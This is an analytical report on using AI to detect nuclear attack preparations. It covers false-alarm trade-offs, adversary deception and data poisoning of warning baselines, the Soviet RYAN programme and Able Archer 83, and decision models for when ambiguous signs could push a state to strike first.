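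The system's inputs also change in a crisis. Units change their radio habits, and cyber attacks or jamming may cut off some sensors. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, gives the example of a headquarters that loses contact with several early-warning sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or an attack. If an AI system wrongly reported a likely attack, a leader might choose to escalate. But a system that saw hundreds of ordinary faults in peacetime might learn to ignore lost sensors, even though in a war the loss could be caused by an attack.

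Alarms on successive crisis days aren't independent. A launcher that moves into a forest on Monday for protection will probably still be there on Thursday. A system that checks every day might raise four alarms about it, and a tired official could easily take them for mounting evidence.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a stricter alarm threshold cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate from 95 per cent to 70 per cent. An alarm on an ordinary day would be about seven times more likely to be right. But the system would miss three in ten real preparations, which a government that feared losing its whole arsenal to a first strike might find intolerable.

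The best setting depends on what each error would cost. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model of this choice and applied it to the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Stripped of its details, their rule is to give a warning when

probability of attack × cost of a missed attack > cost of the alert

For the American fleet in Hawaii, Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert, such as sending ships to sea, at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of an unexpected attack. With those costs, the model recommended an alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though the estimated probability of an attack on Hawaii within two days was too small to show on their chart. They say that they chose the costs from their own sense of history and that the result depends heavily on those choices.

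Applied to nuclear warning with the same costs, the rule would call for an alert every day, even with no evidence. In the illustrative calculation above, the chance of attack preparations on an ordinary day is about one in 18,000, which already exceeds the threshold of one in 100,000. A daily alert is reasonable when the precaution is cheap and harmless. The United States, Britain and France, for example, keep missile submarines at sea all the time instead of waiting for a warning.

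More provocative steps need a higher threshold. If putting bombers on alert carried a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off the war it was meant to guard against, the probability of attack would have to exceed one in 1,000 before the step made sense. That is 100 times the Pearl Harbor threshold. A single threshold for "warning" is therefore a poor design. A government might reasonably ask for another satellite image at a probability of one in 10,000 and telephone the adversary at one in 100, but refuse to move weapons at either probability.

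Two assumptions in the Pearl Harbor model also fit nuclear crises badly. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. American commanders in late 1941 expected war with Japan, whereas most nuclear crises may end without an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell also assume that an alert doesn't change what the adversary does, but a nuclear adversary that saw bombers going on alert might well respond.

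States disagree about which error is worse. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) reviewed 904 Chinese-language writings on military uses of AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom, it found that the writers mostly wanted to prevent missed warnings (false negatives), whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom add that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, hardly mentions false alarms.

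Drawing on Saalman's work, Horowitz and colleagues trace the Chinese concern to fear of a surprise attack that could disarm the country before it noticed. China had a small nuclear force and weak early warning, and American weapons were becoming faster and more precise. Much of this concerns weapons already launched, but the same fear would also be a reason to want a sensitive system for detecting preparations. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country confident that it can retaliate to take fewer risks with automation, because it could survive a missed warning.

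Chinese views vary, however. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report for the view that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other. She also cites a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. China has acquired hundreds of new silos and better sensors since the 2018 review. Its force is now harder to destroy, which should make missed warnings less frightening, but there is no good public evidence on whether its officers see it that way.

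A missed warning can do harm even if no surprise attack follows. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?*, a study of weapons that might or might not carry nuclear warheads, points out that false negatives can raise the risk of escalation before launch, though not after it. For example, a commander who mistook a nuclear missile unit for a conventional one might bomb it during a conventional war, and the adversary might conclude that a campaign against its nuclear forces had begun.

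### Hiding preparations and disguising them

False alarms and missed warnings can come from chance and ambiguity, but an adversary can also cause them deliberately. Concealment can cause missed warnings. Decoys can cause false alarms, or so many doubtful sightings that analysts stop paying attention.

India concealed its preparations for nuclear tests in 1998. American satellites had photographed similar work at the Pokhran test site in 1995, and Washington had pressed the Indian government to call off a test. India learned from the American protests what the satellites could see. In 1998 crews did much of the work at night and put vehicles back in their usual places before morning. India tested on 11 and 13 May, and American intelligence gave no warning.

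This kind of concealment would be harder today because there are many more satellites, and some use radar that works at night. But software that compares one morning's image with the last would detect little change if every vehicle was back in its place. The failure in 1998 was also one of judgment, because India's new governing party had said openly that it wanted nuclear weapons and American officials had not taken this seriously enough. Pokhran was a test site, so the episode shows that a state can hide nuclear work from satellites, but it doesn't show that a state could hide a whole force getting ready for war.

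In 1973 Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, and Israeli analysts watched the build-up. Israel had mobilised at considerable expense during a scare that spring, and no attack had come. In the autumn its military intelligence service again thought war unlikely, until a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The service also believed that Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles, and it interpreted what it saw to fit that belief.

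Software that measures activity against a baseline would be vulnerable to the same method. In the earlier example of a Russian warhead depot, a convoy had a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose Russia, without hiding anything, began sending convoys there so often that satellites detected them in 20 per cent of ordinary weeks instead of 2 per cent. The ratio would fall to two, and a convoy would raise the probability of attack from 0.1 per cent to only 0.2 per cent, instead of 2 per cent.

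Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data from which a system learns. An adversary could do this without tampering with files, by driving lorries around for a few years so that frequent convoys become part of the warning system's baseline. That would be expensive and would wear out crews. A good analyst might ask why the convoys had become so frequent, but could reasonably conclude that the adversary was holding more exercises.

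Image classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which Horowitz and colleagues describe as inputs altered so that a neural network misidentifies them with high confidence. The changes can be so small that a person would hardly notice them. In 2019 there was no known solution, although training a network on altered images reduced the problem somewhat. An attacker would find this easier with a copy of the network, or something close to it, to test the alterations on. A government can therefore protect itself partly by keeping its detectors secret, using several different ones and having people look at important images.

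Forged satellite images are a different threat, because generative software can produce convincing pictures of launchers that don't exist. An adversary would find it difficult to insert a forgery into the stream from a government's own satellites, but much easier to post it online or pass it to a journalist. A warning system that gathers open sources automatically might then treat the forgery and the news reports about it as separate evidence. The forger might also be a third party that wants to provoke a crisis between two states.

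### Whether AI favours the deceiver

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, has made the best-known case that AI will help those who hide more than those who search. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) starts from the deceiver's old advantage of knowing the truth and knowing that the other side is looking for it. AI could make deception systematic, whereas in the past it was often improvised. Even the British planners who persuaded Germany in the Second World War to expect the invasion of France at Calais instead of Normandy were improvising.

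Geist and Blumenthal argue that a military could imitate the radar or infrared signature of an important target by adapting a technique used to make fake photographs of people. One program produces fakes, a second is trained to tell them from real examples, and each improves by learning from the other's results. The military would have plenty of data about its own forces to train on, while the other side would have only scattered and possibly false observations of them.

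An adversary might simply aim to confuse. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines" that would plan where to place decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that neither people nor software could make sense of the scene. An adversary might also target the programs that fuse data from many sensors. These programs use approximations to follow many objects at once, because exact answers would take too long to compute, and an adversary that understood the approximations might exploit them.

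Lin (2025) explains the theory behind this in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's later book on AI and nuclear war. When some of the data may be false, an analyst needs an idea of which reports to ignore, which the data can't supply. More sensors can rule out some false pictures of events, but they also increase the computing needed to find the true one, and Geist argues that this need can grow faster than computing power.

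Lin admires the book but notes that the computing problem is a worst case. Ordinary situations may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Geist is also writing mainly about a harder task than warning, which is destroying an adversary's missiles in a first strike. That would require finding nearly all of them at the same moment, while warning only requires noticing that an unusual number have left their garages. Geist's point about computing is therefore weaker for strategic warning, but his point about false data applies in full.

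States have good reasons to invest in deception even if they never intend to attack. An essay in SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) urges weaker nuclear powers to protect their missiles from a first strike by using AI for concealment, decoys and camouflage, including planning routes for mobile missiles that take account of satellite reconnaissance patterns. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, also advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. If concealment becomes routine, hiding launchers will be a weaker sign that a state plans to use them.

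The main reply to Geist is that an adversary would have to fool many different sources at once. A decoy launcher might look right in a photograph but wrong on radar. If it passed both tests, analysts might still notice that no fuel lorries visited it, that its supposed crew sent no messages and that an informant at the base had never heard of it. If each of four sources had an even chance of being fooled, and their errors were independent, the decoy would fool all four one time in 16.

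Concealment can leave traces too. Blum and Paté-Cornell examine the radio silence of the Japanese carriers from 27 November 1941. American analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines reported no sign of the fleet moving, which readers could take to mean that it was still at home. But radio traffic was normally heavy in some parts of the Pacific, so silence made it less likely that the carriers were there. In their model, each further day of silence slowly raised the probability of an attack on Hawaii. By 6 December, the estimated chance of an attack there within a week was 2.5 per cent. Software could routinely work out what analysts should be seeing and flag anything missing.

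Independent sources protect well against fake objects, but much less well against a false explanation for real ones. If Israel had had radar satellites and perfect radio intercepts in October 1973, they would have confirmed that Egyptian divisions were at the canal, which nobody doubted. Every source could have been accurate, and analysts could still have believed the cover story that the divisions were there for an exercise. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as a single source, and the same caution should apply when one cover story would explain everything the sensors have recorded. The best evidence against such a story is usually something the deceiver would rather not fake, such as live warheads leaving a depot during a supposed drill, or can't easily control, such as an informant who has seen the orders.

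Geist and Blumenthal expect that, as deception improves, both sides will suspect even sincere efforts to build trust, because neither could rule out a trick. An adversary holding a genuine exercise might invite observers, publish its schedule and send its launchers home early, and still fail to convince a government that remembered how Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise in 1973.

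## What happened when the Soviet Union used a computer to watch for attack preparations?

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, and Soviet intelligence officers had standing orders to look for signs that such an exercise was cover for a real attack. The orders were part of RYAN, a programme that combined a computer model with a worldwide search for American attack preparations. The United States wasn't preparing an attack, but officers still sent alarming reports to Moscow. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders believed them.

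The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, called its search for signs of an attack RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often call it VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise". KGB chairman Yuri Andropov announced the search in 1981. In two speeches that spring, published by the National Security Archive (2018), he told officers "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". Many Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, which their government had failed to prepare for despite warnings.

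### A score for Soviet strength

The computer model compared Soviet strength with that of the United States. The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises American presidents on intelligence. The government released the review in 2015 with many passages censored.

According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted military, political and economic elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The Board never saw the list of elements, but heard that they reflected what Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War.

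The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70. Below 40, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee its security. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo, the small committee that ran the country, reportedly received the results once a month.

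A score like this is a poor warning of attack, because it can fall without any American forces moving. If it were a simple ratio of Soviet to American power, for example, a 10 per cent rise in American power with Soviet power unchanged would lower a score of 45 to about 41, almost to the danger level. The KGB linked the score to an attack by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. With no record of past nuclear attacks, the KGB could not check whether the danger level should be 40, 20 or any other number.

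One partly censored passage in the Board's report connects a score below 40 with a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks. Because of the censorship, readers can't tell who made this claim or how reliable it was. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and it couldn't tell how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. But it suspected that they found a numerical score persuasive, since almost all of them had trained as engineers.

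### The worldwide search for signs

The other part of RYAN depended on people. According to Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study published by the CIA, KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some developing countries received their first instructions in November 1981. Soviet military intelligence had similar orders, and the East German and Czechoslovak services helped.

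In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent a longer directive to its stations in NATO countries. Headquarters estimated that a surprise attack would come seven to ten days after Western leaders made a preliminary decision to launch one, so officers had to look for signs of that decision as well as military preparations. The examples below come from the Board and from *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020), which is based largely on the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. The ordinary explanations are illustrative.

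| What officers were to watch for | Why it might precede an attack | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually full car parks at government buildings | Officials working on war plans | A budget deadline |
| Officials suddenly leaving dinners and receptions | An emergency summons | A vote or a minor crisis |
| Blood drives | Hospitals preparing for casualties | A routine appeal for donors |
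| Movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings | Owners protecting their wealth | Sales and exhibitions |
| Mass slaughter of livestock | Stockpiling of food | Prices or disease |
| More intensive maintenance of nuclear missiles | Crews preparing to launch | Repairs or an inspection |

The National Security Archive notes that the directive also covered missile depots, communications lines and the people who would make nuclear decisions, all of which might have revealed a real attack. But it considers many of the other indicators very poor. Officers would also have needed to know what was normal, such as the usual number of cars outside a ministry at midnight.

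The two parts of RYAN were eventually supposed to be combined. Miles describes a research project, an early attempt at fusion, to build a computer system that could assess political, military, economic and civil-defence indicators together, because people couldn't read so much material quickly enough. In 1983 the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services were still arguing about which indicators to include and how much weight to give each one, and they didn't settle on a final list of 292 until 1986.

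### How the reports confirmed Moscow's fears

The best-known evidence of how the search worked comes from the KGB's London station, where Oleg Gordievsky was secretly working for British intelligence. None of the political officers assigned to RYAN there believed an attack was imminent, but they sent whatever they could find because headquarters kept asking for it.

In March 1984, for example, the head of the station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report about cruise missiles. KGB reports usually didn't name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken a news item for secret intelligence.

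The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list. Headquarters replied that this was especially interesting. The Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' anxiety led to more reports and the reports increased their anxiety. Headquarters added to the cycle by telling London that a NATO document on better crisis communications was another significant sign of preparations for a sudden attack.

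Misjudging how often stations send alarming reports in ordinary times can greatly inflate the estimated chance of attack. Suppose that a KGB station would send an alarming report in 95 per cent of the fortnights when an attack was in preparation, and in 90 per cent of ordinary fortnights. The likelihood ratio is then 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so the report is almost no evidence of an attack. But an analyst in Moscow who thought that stations sent such reports in only 10 per cent of ordinary fortnights would use a ratio of 9.5. If three stations sent alarming reports in the same fortnight and the analyst treated them as independent, a chance of attack of one in 1,000 would appear to rise to 46 per cent. With the correct ratio, it would stay close to one in 1,000.

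One of the KGB's rules might have prevented this mistake. Stations had to report every two weeks even without new information, which could have given Moscow a record of how often there was nothing new to report. But the London station often missed these reports and needed reminders, while Moscow praised it for the story about blood donors.

The London examples call for some caution because they come from a single station. Most also date from early 1984, after the NATO exercise, so they don't show what Soviet leaders had read before it. But the officers' behavior isn't surprising, because they could get into trouble for missing a sign and risked little by reporting one that meant nothing.

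### Able Archer 83

NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November 1983, at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres with real troops. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In its scenario, Soviet-led forces had invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

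NATO held an exercise of this kind every year, but relations with the Soviet Union were unusually bad in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners feared these could reach Moscow within minutes. Andropov, who now led the Soviet Union, was seriously ill.

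The exercise also had some new features. NATO tested a new procedure for sending nuclear release messages, and its forces moved on paper from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert. The Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. A Soviet observer might well have had trouble telling them from real warheads.

The Soviet reaction was much stronger than in earlier years. The Board's report lists several measures:

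- Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- From 4 to 10 November the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Some forces stood ready around the clock to act within 30 minutes, with priority targets already assigned.
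- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during previous Able Archers.

Moving warheads out of storage is one of the better indicators of nuclear attack, but in this case Soviet forces moved them and did not attack. Whether the purpose was protection, retaliation or a show of readiness, an American warning system that relied heavily on this indicator would have raised a false alarm.

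American intelligence knew about only part of this at the time. The suspension of flights began close to a Soviet national holiday, so at first it didn't look abnormal. Flights had been suspended for nearly a week before analysts noticed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, and they didn't learn how far the alert extended until two weeks after the exercise.

When some signs of the Soviet activity did come through, Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, recommended not raising American readiness. If American forces had also gone on alert, Soviet intelligence would have seen real preparations during a simulated nuclear war. The Board called his recommendation fortuitous but ill-informed, because nobody had told him or the other officers what the Soviet activity might mean. Perroots later became more worried about the episode, and a letter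 he wrote as he retired in January 1989 prompted the Board's review.

### The dispute over Soviet fears

American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They thought the talk of war was mostly propaganda, intended to stop the new missiles and turn Western voters against President Reagan. They repeated this judgement in August.

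The Board thought this far too confident. The agencies had admitted they knew little about the Soviet leaders' state of mind and hadn't been able to examine in detail how Moscow saw NATO's exercises. They had also assumed that units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. After reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials, the Board concluded that important Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack. It was more cautious about Able Archer, saying that the Soviet worry was real but its depth was "difficult to gauge". It wanted future estimates to set out rival explanations and the risk of wrongly rejecting each one.

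Miles objects that this evidence is nearly all Western and that the story of a near-war depends heavily on Gordievsky's recollections. Gordievsky described an urgent KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. Records from East Germany and Czechoslovakia show that officials knew the plan for Able Archer in advance and treated the exercise as routine. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report covered it in barely more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, saw no sign that NATO was preparing for war. Soviet officers also listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to launch.

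Miles adds that RYAN was too unfinished to have caused a crisis. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought RYAN was a waste of time. The Politburo's next two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic matters.

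The strongest published evidence on the other side is a collection of Soviet documents and interviews that the National Security Archive published two years before Miles's article. The Archive thought they confirmed a real fear of attack. Eight days after Able Archer ended, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. A confidential article in the general staff's journal repeated the warning in February 1984. Ustinov's article was public and may have been partly propaganda, but the journal was written for Soviet officers.

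The Archive's collection also weakens two of Miles's arguments. Miles points out that Soviet memoirs don't mention Able Archer. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who didn't remember the name when an interviewer asked, called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. Politburo records may also be a poor guide, because Andropov was governing largely from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's guards recalled no emergency visits there, and that the Politburo did hold an emergency meeting over the airliner.

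Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the simulated use of nuclear weapons. Ending it then would be odd for anyone expecting a real strike. But according to the Board, the suspension of flights lasted until the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th. If the Board is right, this argument is much weaker.

Some of the disagreement about RYAN arises because the name covers both reporting by KGB officers abroad and the computer system for assessing the indicators. In the same round of talks in October 1983, Kryuchkov also said that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. This reporting was therefore under way while the computer system was still in development. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who said that information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Miles makes a good case that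 Soviet leaders received no computer warning of an attack in November 1983. He has less evidence about how reports from KGB stations affected the leaders' general view of the United States, since most KGB archives remain closed.

General Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces at the time, gives perhaps the most convincing account of the exercise. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was not planning a nuclear strike. In the interview that the National Security Archive published, he added that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. He said that missile forces went on combat alert but never came close to launching. The alert doesn't prove that Soviet leaders expected war, because a government might reasonably order one even if it put the chance of attack at one in 1,000. The Archive says there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

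Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account but doubts that Able Archer was a good test of how stable the nuclear balance was. Soviet observers had seen the exercise before and knew its script, so it put little pressure on them. He suggests that the false missile alarm of September 1983 may be more informative. The duty officer and the general staff dismissed it, possibly because they already thought a real attack unlikely.

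### What RYAN can show about modern systems

RYAN is weak evidence about how accurately modern software would detect preparations for an attack. It had no programs that could find vehicles in satellite images or summarise thousands of reports, and KGB employees entered its data by hand. The United States wasn't preparing to strike, so the case also can't show whether RYAN would have detected a real attack.

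We can learn more from the Soviet case about how people use such a system. If the Board is right, Soviet leaders' fears shaped what their officers looked for, and the results increased those fears. A language model could repeat this mistake much faster. If an agency told it to search the world's news for signs of war, it could find a thousand blood drives in an hour. Software could also help by counting the blood drives in ordinary years or by matching an urgent cable to the newspaper story it came from. But someone would have to request those checks, and the officials in charge in Moscow were asking for more signs of war.

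If Miles is right, part of the reason for the calm in 1983 was that intelligence officers didn't trust RYAN. They also had a spy inside NATO and could listen to its communications. The calm is less reassuring today because officials might trust a modern system much more. If they had seen software count vehicles correctly every day for five years, they might also believe its estimate of the chance of war, even though accurate counts wouldn't show how good that estimate was.

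On the American side, faster analysis might have made Perroots's decision harder. With modern satellites and software, he might have learned within hours that Soviet aircraft were on alert and that helicopters were delivering nuclear weapons to their units. This accurate information would have given him a much stronger reason to recommend an American alert.

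## When could ambiguous signs lead a state to strike first?

Ambiguous signs are most likely to lead a state to strike first when its leaders think that an attack on them is quite probable and that striking first would spare their country much of the damage. If they hold only one of these beliefs, waiting is usually the better choice. Machine analysis can strengthen both beliefs, because software that detects launchers leaving their garrisons can also help an attacker find them.

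### The burglar downstairs

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the classic account of the problem. He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot first for fear that the burglar, expecting to be shot, will shoot.

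In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the RAND paper behind that chapter, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players, each slightly afraid of the other, could increase each other's fear until both had reason to attack.

In his first model, by contrast, the danger jumped at a threshold instead of building up gradually. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally, for instance out of madness or by mistake. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim of surprise −0.5. When each player had a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both still did best by holding back, and their fear of each other added nothing to the original risk. But if one player's chance rose above 50 per cent, the other had good reason to attack in self-defence, and the first player would know this and attack too.

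### A rule for striking first

A simpler version of this threshold uses three numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is about to strike, *S* the loss from being struck first, and *R* the loss suffered after striking first. If neither side strikes, the loss is zero.

expected loss from waiting = *p* × *S*

loss from striking first = *R*

Striking first looks better only when *R* is smaller than *p* × *S*, which means:

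*p* > *R* ÷ *S*

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out an equivalent threshold, which he called the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he asked how likely an American attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. If American forces were very vulnerable to surprise, he thought, the threshold might be so low that a Soviet attack could seem "a rational response even to highly ambiguous indications".

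*R* includes fallout, lost allies, responsibility for starting a nuclear war, and retaliation by whatever weapons survive the first strike. If *R* is as large as *S*, even certainty that an attack is coming doesn't make striking first the better choice. The rule assumes that leaders must decide at once and that *R* is the same whether or not the other side meant to attack. Real leaders are unlikely to do this calculation, but it shows which beliefs would push them towards a strike.

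Suppose *S* is 100. Before any alarm, a president puts *p*, the chance of attack, at 0.05 and expects a first strike to prevent only a tenth of the damage, so *R* is 90. Then an alarm raises *p* to 0.5. Separately, better tracking of the adversary's mobile launchers would let a first strike destroy more of them, which lowers *R* to 40.

| What has changed | *p* | *R* ÷ *S* | Expected loss from waiting | Loss from striking first | Better choice |
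|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 90 | Wait |
| Alarm only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 90 | Wait |
| Better tracking only | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5 | 40 | Wait |
| Alarm and better tracking | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 40 | Strike |

Neither change crosses the threshold alone, but the two together do. A government could therefore review its new alarm software and its new tracking software separately, correctly conclude that neither alone gives it a reason to strike first, and miss the danger of using both.

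The result also depends on how much the president trusts the alarm. An alarm would raise *p* from 0.05 to 0.5 if the system caught 95 per cent of real preparations and gave false alarms in 5 per cent of other crises. If an adversary's defensive precautions set it off in 40 per cent of those other crises, as in an earlier example, the probability after an alarm would be only 0.11. Waiting would then have an expected loss of 11, against 40 for striking. A president who wrongly believed the false-alarm rate was 5 per cent would follow the rule correctly and strike, which would be a terrible mistake.

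People have trusted military machines too much before. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews decided whether to fire, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". A president would have more advisers and more time than a Patriot crew, but would know even less about how the software worked.

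### When extra time removes the case for striking

The table forces the president to choose immediately. Suppose instead that evidence due in 12 hours will settle whether the adversary is preparing to attack. If it isn't, nobody strikes. If it is, there is some chance, *w*, that its attack will arrive before the evidence does. Otherwise the president can still strike first:

expected loss from waiting for evidence = *p* × [*w* × *S* + (1 − *w*) × *R*]

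If there is a one-in-ten chance that the attack comes first, the figures in the last row of the table give a loss from waiting of 0.5 × (10 + 36), or 23, compared with 40 from striking immediately. Waiting is better unless the chance that the attack comes first exceeds two in three.

Even if the evidence were right only nine times in ten, the expected loss from waiting would be about 28, still well below 40. Waiting would also reduce the president's chance of starting a needless war, by striking an adversary that wasn't preparing to attack, from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

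The hours that faster image analysis saves could therefore be very valuable. In the earlier example of warheads moving 72 hours before an attack, software saved 19.5 hours, more than enough for a wait like this one. But the extra time helps only if new evidence can arrive. If satellites keep photographing the same launchers and no informant can report on their orders, the president will face the same choice 12 hours later, with less time left.

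Waiting can also look worse if the chance to limit the damage is disappearing. Suppose the adversary's launchers are still close to their garrisons but will scatter into forests within 12 hours, raising *R* from 40 to 90. Even if perfect evidence were on the way, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.5 × (10 + 81), or 45.5, and striking immediately would again look better. An early warning that launchers are starting to move could then leave the president feeling rushed instead of giving them more time to think.

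### Preparing to attack and preparing to retaliate

An adversary might scatter its launchers because it fears an attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing a preemptive attack may look similar to one that expects an imminent strike and is preparing to launch under attack. Both need crews at their posts, missiles ready to fire quickly and working links between leaders and forces. The main difference is the order the leaders intend to give, and they may not have decided on it yet.

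A frightened state might look more threatening than an aggressive one. It would want to move its launchers to safety quickly and might hide where they were going, while a state planning a surprise attack might leave some of its own launchers in their garages.

Each side's precautions can then look to the other like signs of a coming attack. Imagine that the United States puts bombers on alert after an ambiguous report, and Russia sees this and disperses some launchers. When American analysts report the dispersal, the United States puts more bombers on alert, and Russia sends submarines to sea. Suppose the analysts treat each Russian move as three times as likely if Russia is preparing to attack as if it isn't. Starting from 5 per cent, their estimate of the chance that Russia is preparing to attack would rise to 14 per cent after the first move, 32 per cent after the second and 59 per cent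 after a third. If *R* ÷ *S* is 0.4, the third move would push the estimate past the threshold, although neither government had planned to attack.

It is a mistake to interpret Russia's moves without considering what may have prompted them. If Russia would almost certainly disperse its launchers after seeing American bombers on alert, whatever its intentions, the dispersal is very weak evidence of an attack. Its likelihood ratio would be close to one, and the estimated probability of an attack would stay near 5 per cent. Warning software could correct for this only if it had an accurate record of what its own country's forces had done and when the other side could have seen it.

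Schelling found the gradual increase in danger he was looking for when he added imperfect warning systems to his model. He called such a system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness" in facing the burglar. It might mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. When an attack seems more likely, a government may require less evidence before it responds, so as not to miss a real one. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other government reason to require less evidence too.

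For example, suppose each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adjusts to the other side in a way that adds half a percentage point to its own risk for every point of the other's. The risk would settle at 2 per cent on each side. If the adjustment added 0.9 of a point instead, the risk would settle at 10 per cent. If the adjustment added a full point or more, the risk would keep rising.

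In Schelling's model, a false alarm leads straight to an attack. This assumption fits a state ready to launch on warning better than one studying satellite images days in advance, which would more likely respond to a false alarm by putting extra bombers on alert. But the other side can see those bombers and may become willing to act on weaker evidence itself, so a slower version of the same process is possible.

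Both sides would be safer if each agreed to demand more evidence before striking, but neither could easily check that the other had done so. Schelling noted that the standard depends partly on how long a government will wait to be sure, which an outsider can't observe. An alarm threshold set in software would be just as hard to see. Schelling also warned that some technical improvements to warning systems might lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

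### Predicting, preempting and enabling action

*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a 2020 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, examined 28 technologies for watching an adversary's forces and identified eight features that could increase the risk of escalation. Three of these concern what a state could do with the information it collects. The last column of the table relates them to the rule for striking first.

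| Feature | What it lets a state do | Example | Main effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Anticipate an adversary's actions instead of reacting afterwards | Software that spots unusual patterns and gives earlier warning | Changes *p* |
| Preemptive | Act against an adversary's plans before they are complete | A drone that sees mobile missiles leaving their garrison in time to destroy them or the road | Lowers *R* |
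| Action-enabling | Use military options it didn't have before | Drones that supply target locations in real time | Lowers *R* |

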